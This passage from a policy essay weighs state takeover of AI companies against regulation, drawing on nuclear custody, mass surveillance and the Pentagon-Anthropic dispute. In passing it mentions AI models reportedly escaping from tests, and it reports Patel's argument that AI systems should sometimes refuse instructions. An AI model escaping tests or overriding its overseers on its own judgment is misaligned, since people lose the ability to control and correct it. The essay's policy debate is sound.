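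The same uncertainty affects the choice between forms of control. China would have little reason to object to an American law requiring safety tests, and might welcome one. Security clearances and classified research would be harder for outsiders to interpret, because governments use them to keep dangerous technology from spreading and also to hide weapons programmes.

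## Who should hold such power, a company or the state?

A government that could take over an AI developer would still need a good reason to do it. Supporters of a takeover usually appeal to democracy. They argue that AI may give its holder power over everyone else, and that only people whom voters can remove should have such power. Many opponents also appeal to democracy, because they fear that a government with sole control of AI would no longer need to answer to voters.

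### The case for the state

No one accepts private nuclear arsenals, and few people would change their minds if the owner were careful and well-meaning. Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion that American law already lets citizens own guns but not nuclear bombs. The police can deal with a dangerous gun owner, but a whole city's safety would depend on the good character of a private owner of a bomb.

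AI companies could acquire that sort of power without outsiders noticing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their models internally, warns that developers may gain abilities that people associate with states, such as advanced cyberweapons and sophisticated intelligence analysis, but without a state's democratic checks. Outside researchers can examine a released model, but they may not know that an unreleased one exists. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in internet cryptography, and the public still doesn't know which algorithms are affected.

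Voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Altman. AI companies have tried to make up for this by imitating public institutions, for example by writing "constitutions" for their models. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) accepts that such documents may improve a company's procedures, but argues that they don't explain why the company has the right to make the rules. The paper proposes public law that binds the companies and gives the people affected ways to contest the rules, an approach that does not depend on public ownership.

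The profit motive is another reason to distrust private holders. In August the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that OpenAI and Anthropic began as alternatives to profit-driven companies such as Google but became profit-driven themselves. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning the companies' research into national laboratories under congressional oversight and running their data centres like public utilities. The laboratories would publish their models, refuse advertising money and pay civil service salaries.

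Schneier and Sanders's plan applies only if the companies fail in the financial markets, and by early December investors valued Anthropic at about $1.63 trillion. The plan also has little to do with weapons, since they want to preserve a useful service and regard the pursuit of human-level AI as fanciful. Their argument therefore doesn't support nationalising AI companies on the grounds that AI resembles a bomb.

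In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control while other people's jobs, freedom and lives are at stake. He began with the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in Anthropic's draft bill, which he described as permission to kill up to 50 people. That description is unfair, because a threshold for an emergency order does not make smaller disasters lawful.

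Ackerman's better evidence comes from the companies' own staff. In September Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who stayed, responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Ackerman adds that people outside the laboratories can't tell whether the companies are building a machine that could cause human extinction or inflating a financial bubble.

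If Hubinger is even roughly right, no private company should be free to take such a risk for everyone else. But a government laboratory that built the same models at the same speed would take the same risk. Hubinger's estimate therefore supports slowing or stopping the work, but supports state ownership only if the state would be more cautious. American officials who talk of a new Manhattan Project mostly want to go faster.

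According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman said in March that it "might be better" if the government built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He added that he didn't know, and that the government building it seemed unlikely on the current course.

The democratic argument for state control is strongest when the whole constitutional system takes part in the decision. Gruber observed that Congress was absent from the dispute over Claude, and that the administration had even renamed the Department of Defense, although only Congress can change its legal name. The officials who confronted Anthropic answered to an elected president, but legislators had never voted on the limits the company wanted to keep. A takeover that Congress debated and authorised would have much more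 democratic legitimacy than one that a defence secretary ordered.

### What a government could do to its own citizens

A government could use AI to find out who attended a protest or to frighten a single journalist. A president can't use a nuclear weapon for either purpose, so nuclear weapons are almost useless for governing a country.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of using AI to watch every security camera in America. He assumed that there are 100 million cameras and that a model examines one frame from each every ten seconds. If a frame takes about 1,000 tokens (the units in which a model processes data) and a million tokens cost ten cents, this would cost roughly $30 billion a year. Patel expects the price of a given AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would bring the annual cost down to $300 million in two years. His estimate leaves out the cost of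 obtaining the footage, much of which belongs to private owners. But if prices fall as fast as he expects, then even if the true cost were ten times his estimate, it would reach $300 million only a year later.

The law may not prevent this. Agencies can already buy some data, and Americans generally have weak constitutional protection for whatever they have shared with a bank or phone company. Patel also notes that the National Security Agency used the Patriot Act of 2001 to justify collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A secret court approved the programme, and the public learned of it only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. People who remembered this were less reassured when the Pentagon said it wanted Claude only for lawful purposes.

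AI could also end governments' dependence on soldiers and police officers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that this dependence limits rulers even without a constitution, because soldiers and police can refuse orders or let a government fall if it harms the people they come from. Patel's example is the night the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, when East German border guards did not fire on the crowds. Drones and automated police would have no family ties to the public that might lead them to disobey. A government with enough AI might also predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on officials.

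*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this reasoning to an American government project to build superintelligence. Supporters hope that the system would give the United States a decisive advantage over other countries. The paper argues that whoever controlled it would gain a similar advantage over Congress, the courts and the public, so democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people.

Some conservatives share this fear. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, warned in June that direct government ownership could leave America with "a CCP-style social credit system", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Later that day, Trump said he planned to discuss a federal "partnership" with AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Sacks invests in technology companies, so he has a financial reason to oppose state ownership, but the risk he describes doesn't depend on his motives.

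Private ownership is a weak defence against a government using AI to spy on people. A government that doesn't own Anthropic can still buy another company's model or download an open one. Patel thinks a refusal by all the leading companies would delay this by about a year. He concludes that only laws and strong public norms can keep the government from using AI in this way.

Independent companies still help, because they employ people who understand the technology and don't work for the president. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, considers what would happen if a single project replaced them. Fewer outsiders would be able to detect misconduct, such as someone secretly training a model to be loyal to the president. Congress could write safeguards into the project's rules, but the people running it might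 ignore them once they had enough power, and rival companies are harder to get rid of than rules. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very uncertain.

State ownership would also affect customers abroad. Dean Ball told the Hoover Institution that, when he worked in government, he used to reassure foreign officials that they were dealing with Microsoft and not with Washington. He thinks Chinese technology companies struggle to win the same trust because everyone regards them as assets of the Chinese military.

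### Neither is a fit holder

Patel accepts that it is crazy to trust private companies with superintelligence, but he doesn't think trusting the Pentagon or the White House would be better, because "nobody's qualified".

Amodei reaches a similar conclusion in his June essay. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wants checks on both. He notes that companies have behaved like states before, as the East India Company did. For governments, he proposes that Congress ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying personal data for mass analysis. He also suggests that a court or legal panel might hold an off switch for military systems, and that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. For companies, he proposes regulation and a stronger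 separation of powers within the firm, and he cites the independent trust that appoints most of Anthropic's board.

The trust can restrain a reckless chief executive, but voters don't choose its members, so it does little to address the complaint that a private body is making public decisions. That leaves regulation as the main public check in Amodei's scheme.

Patel distrusts regulation too. He says terms such as "catastrophic risk" are so vague that a law based on them would give a future despot "a fully loaded bazooka". Officials could call a model deceptive because it criticised the government's tariffs, or call it a threat to national security because it refused to help with surveillance. The Pentagon had already used laws written for other purposes against Anthropic, and he asks what it would do with a law designed for AI.

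The lack of an AI law did not protect Anthropic, since officials used other laws against it. In the court cases that followed, the company won under the narrower of the two supply-chain statutes and lost under the broader one. This suggests that if the government is going to pressure AI companies anyway, a law that defines specific dangers and guarantees a hearing may protect them better than no law at all, though Patel is right about badly drafted laws.

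Several governments could also share the power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) finds that private companies lack the legitimacy to make decisions for all humanity, and that other countries may see a national project as a threat. It proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* likewise favours a temporary project led by a coalition of democracies over a private or single-government project. An American president would find it harder to turn a shared project against domestic opponents, but allies could do little to prevent this if all the computers were in the United States.

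### Can people who want regulation object to the Pentagon?

After the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, the investor Marc Andreessen said that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. The charge applies to people such as Rob Wiblin, who had spent years calling for more oversight of AI developers and then took Anthropic's side.

Wiblin replies that Andreessen reduces many separate questions to a single scale from less government to more. He says a person may want the fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object if the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through. Supporters of oversight had asked for safety standards, not for officials to punish a company for refusing to help with mass surveillance.

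A safety law would apply to every developer, set out the rules in advance and allow appeals, whereas the Pentagon singled out one company without first giving it a hearing. In *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he thinks the Pentagon could reasonably refuse any contract that limits what it may do, but not sign one and then threaten to destroy the company unless it accepted new terms. Patel says that as defence secretary he too would have stopped using Claude, because an army can't let a contractor switch off something it relies on.

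Palmer Luckey of Anduril argued that people who believe in democracy should want elected leaders to decide how the military behaves. Wiblin cites a YouGov poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company limits on military use as to oppose them. The poll is weak evidence, because opinion polls don't determine policy. His better point is that people in a democracy may decline to work on projects they think are wrong. He also says a far-sighted defence secretary might want such limits, to restrain a less scrupulous successor.

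Andreessen's charge still has some force, because people who ask for a law to control AI must expect officials they distrust to enforce it. Wiblin acknowledges a similar tension in his example of someone who thinks cities should decide where housing goes but whose mayor blocks all of it. That person can support the process and fight the decision, but can't assume the process will produce the decisions they want. Supporters of AI regulation should therefore care about appeals and narrow definitions at least as much as the regulator's strength.

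### The record of state custody

States have held nuclear weapons for more than 80 years, so there is good evidence of how they look after a technology they keep from everyone else.

The American president's sole power to order a nuclear strike has few limits in practice. The Congressional Research Service says the president may ask military leaders for advice, but they must then transmit and carry out the order. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the arrangement is meant to keep a rogue commander from launching a weapon and let the president respond quickly to an attack. It does much less to prevent an unwise first strike. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but they might have only minutes to decide whether an order is legal. The air force removed Major Harold Hering from missile duty after he asked in 1973, while training to launch missiles, how he could know that an order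 came from a sane president.

Gibbons notes that members of Congress have proposed bills to limit the president's power to strike first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with the policy, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a strike. The American president can still order one alone. State ownership has put the weapons under an elected leader without subjecting the most important decision to checks and balances.

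Governments have also had serious accidents. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1980 a technician dropped a tool in an Arkansas missile silo, puncturing the missile's fuel tank. The leaking fuel exploded, killing an airman and throwing the warhead out of the silo.

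Individuals sometimes prevented worse outcomes. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm. Nobody knows whether his superiors would have retaliated if he had passed it on as genuine. Patel uses the case to argue that an AI system should also sometimes refuse instructions, but he admits that some people may see a dangerous malfunction in a refusal that others admire.

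Secrecy made it harder for the public to learn from such mistakes. The engineer wrote his report on the North Carolina accident in 1969, but the public could not read it until 2013. In 1949, staff at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air during a secret test, and people living nearby did not find out until 1986. The Atomic Energy Commission assured families downwind of the Nevada test site that they were safe, but in 1990 Congress apologised to them and offered payments to those with certain cancers. The commission could hide its failures because it owned the programme, regulated it and decided what was secret. AI companies have at least reported some cases in which their models escaped from tests, whereas a government laboratory could classify such reports.

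The best argument for state custody is that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no terrorist group is known to have obtained one. It would be rash to expect a dozen private owners competing for customers to have done as well.

States' record of restraint with nuclear weapons is hard to interpret. Fear of retaliation kept nuclear states from attacking one another, and luck helped. There are no private arsenals to compare with theirs. Dictatorships such as the Soviet Union and North Korea also showed restraint, so the record is poor evidence that democratic accountability caused it.

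A state can keep nuclear weapons in storage, but it would want to use AI every day for intelligence, policing and administration, and could misuse it without starting a war. Government collection of phone records, which became public only through a leak, is a closer precedent for that danger than the decades without a nuclear strike.

### What would justify a takeover?

For the nuclear precedent to justify taking over an AI company, at least five things would have to be true:

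1. Tests show that the company's models could cause mass death or overpower the state. A forecast is not enough.
2. The state would handle the models more safely than the company does, and would not simply build them faster.
3. A takeover would contain the danger, because rivals could not soon match the models and thieves did not already have copies.
4. Licensing, security rules and the power to stop a release or a training run had failed, or plainly would fail.
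5. Congress had authorised the takeover, and courts and independent inspectors could prevent the government from using the models against its own citizens.

By the end of 1945 atomic weapons clearly met the first condition, and they nearly met the third because fissile material was so hard to make. Today's AI models meet neither, since no published test shows such power and open models follow the leading ones within months. The fifth condition is also far from met. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines how to limit the harm if the government centralises development anyway, but Congress has not yet written any such safeguards into law.

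Someone who shares Hubinger's fears could object that it may be too late to act by the time tests satisfy the first condition. That is a good reason for Congress to decide now what evidence would trigger a takeover, who would run the company and when the arrangement would end. But it doesn't justify seizing a company on a guess, because a government that made a mistake might be very reluctant to give the models back.

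Weaker measures require much less. A law that makes developers test their models and lets officials block a release needs only a serious risk to the public and a regulator able to recognise it. It works even if ten companies hold similar models, because it applies to all of them. Security rules are justified if a stolen model could do great harm, whoever owns the original. Limits on government surveillance would be worth having even if AI posed no other danger and the nuclear comparison were wrong.

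Public shareholding lies between regulation and a takeover. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests small non-voting public stakes in companies that benefit from public computing, contracts or energy. These stakes would give the public a share of the profits, and a government could defend them simply as a return on public support, but they would do nothing to prevent a disaster.

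A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI of 50 per cent of their stock and put the shares in a public fund (Fortune, 2026). The government would have voting shares and equal representation on each board, and could block harmful decisions (Schneier, 2026, *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*). But it could also use that power to block a company's refusal to help with surveillance, so a stake that large would need nearly the same safeguards against abuse as outright ownership.
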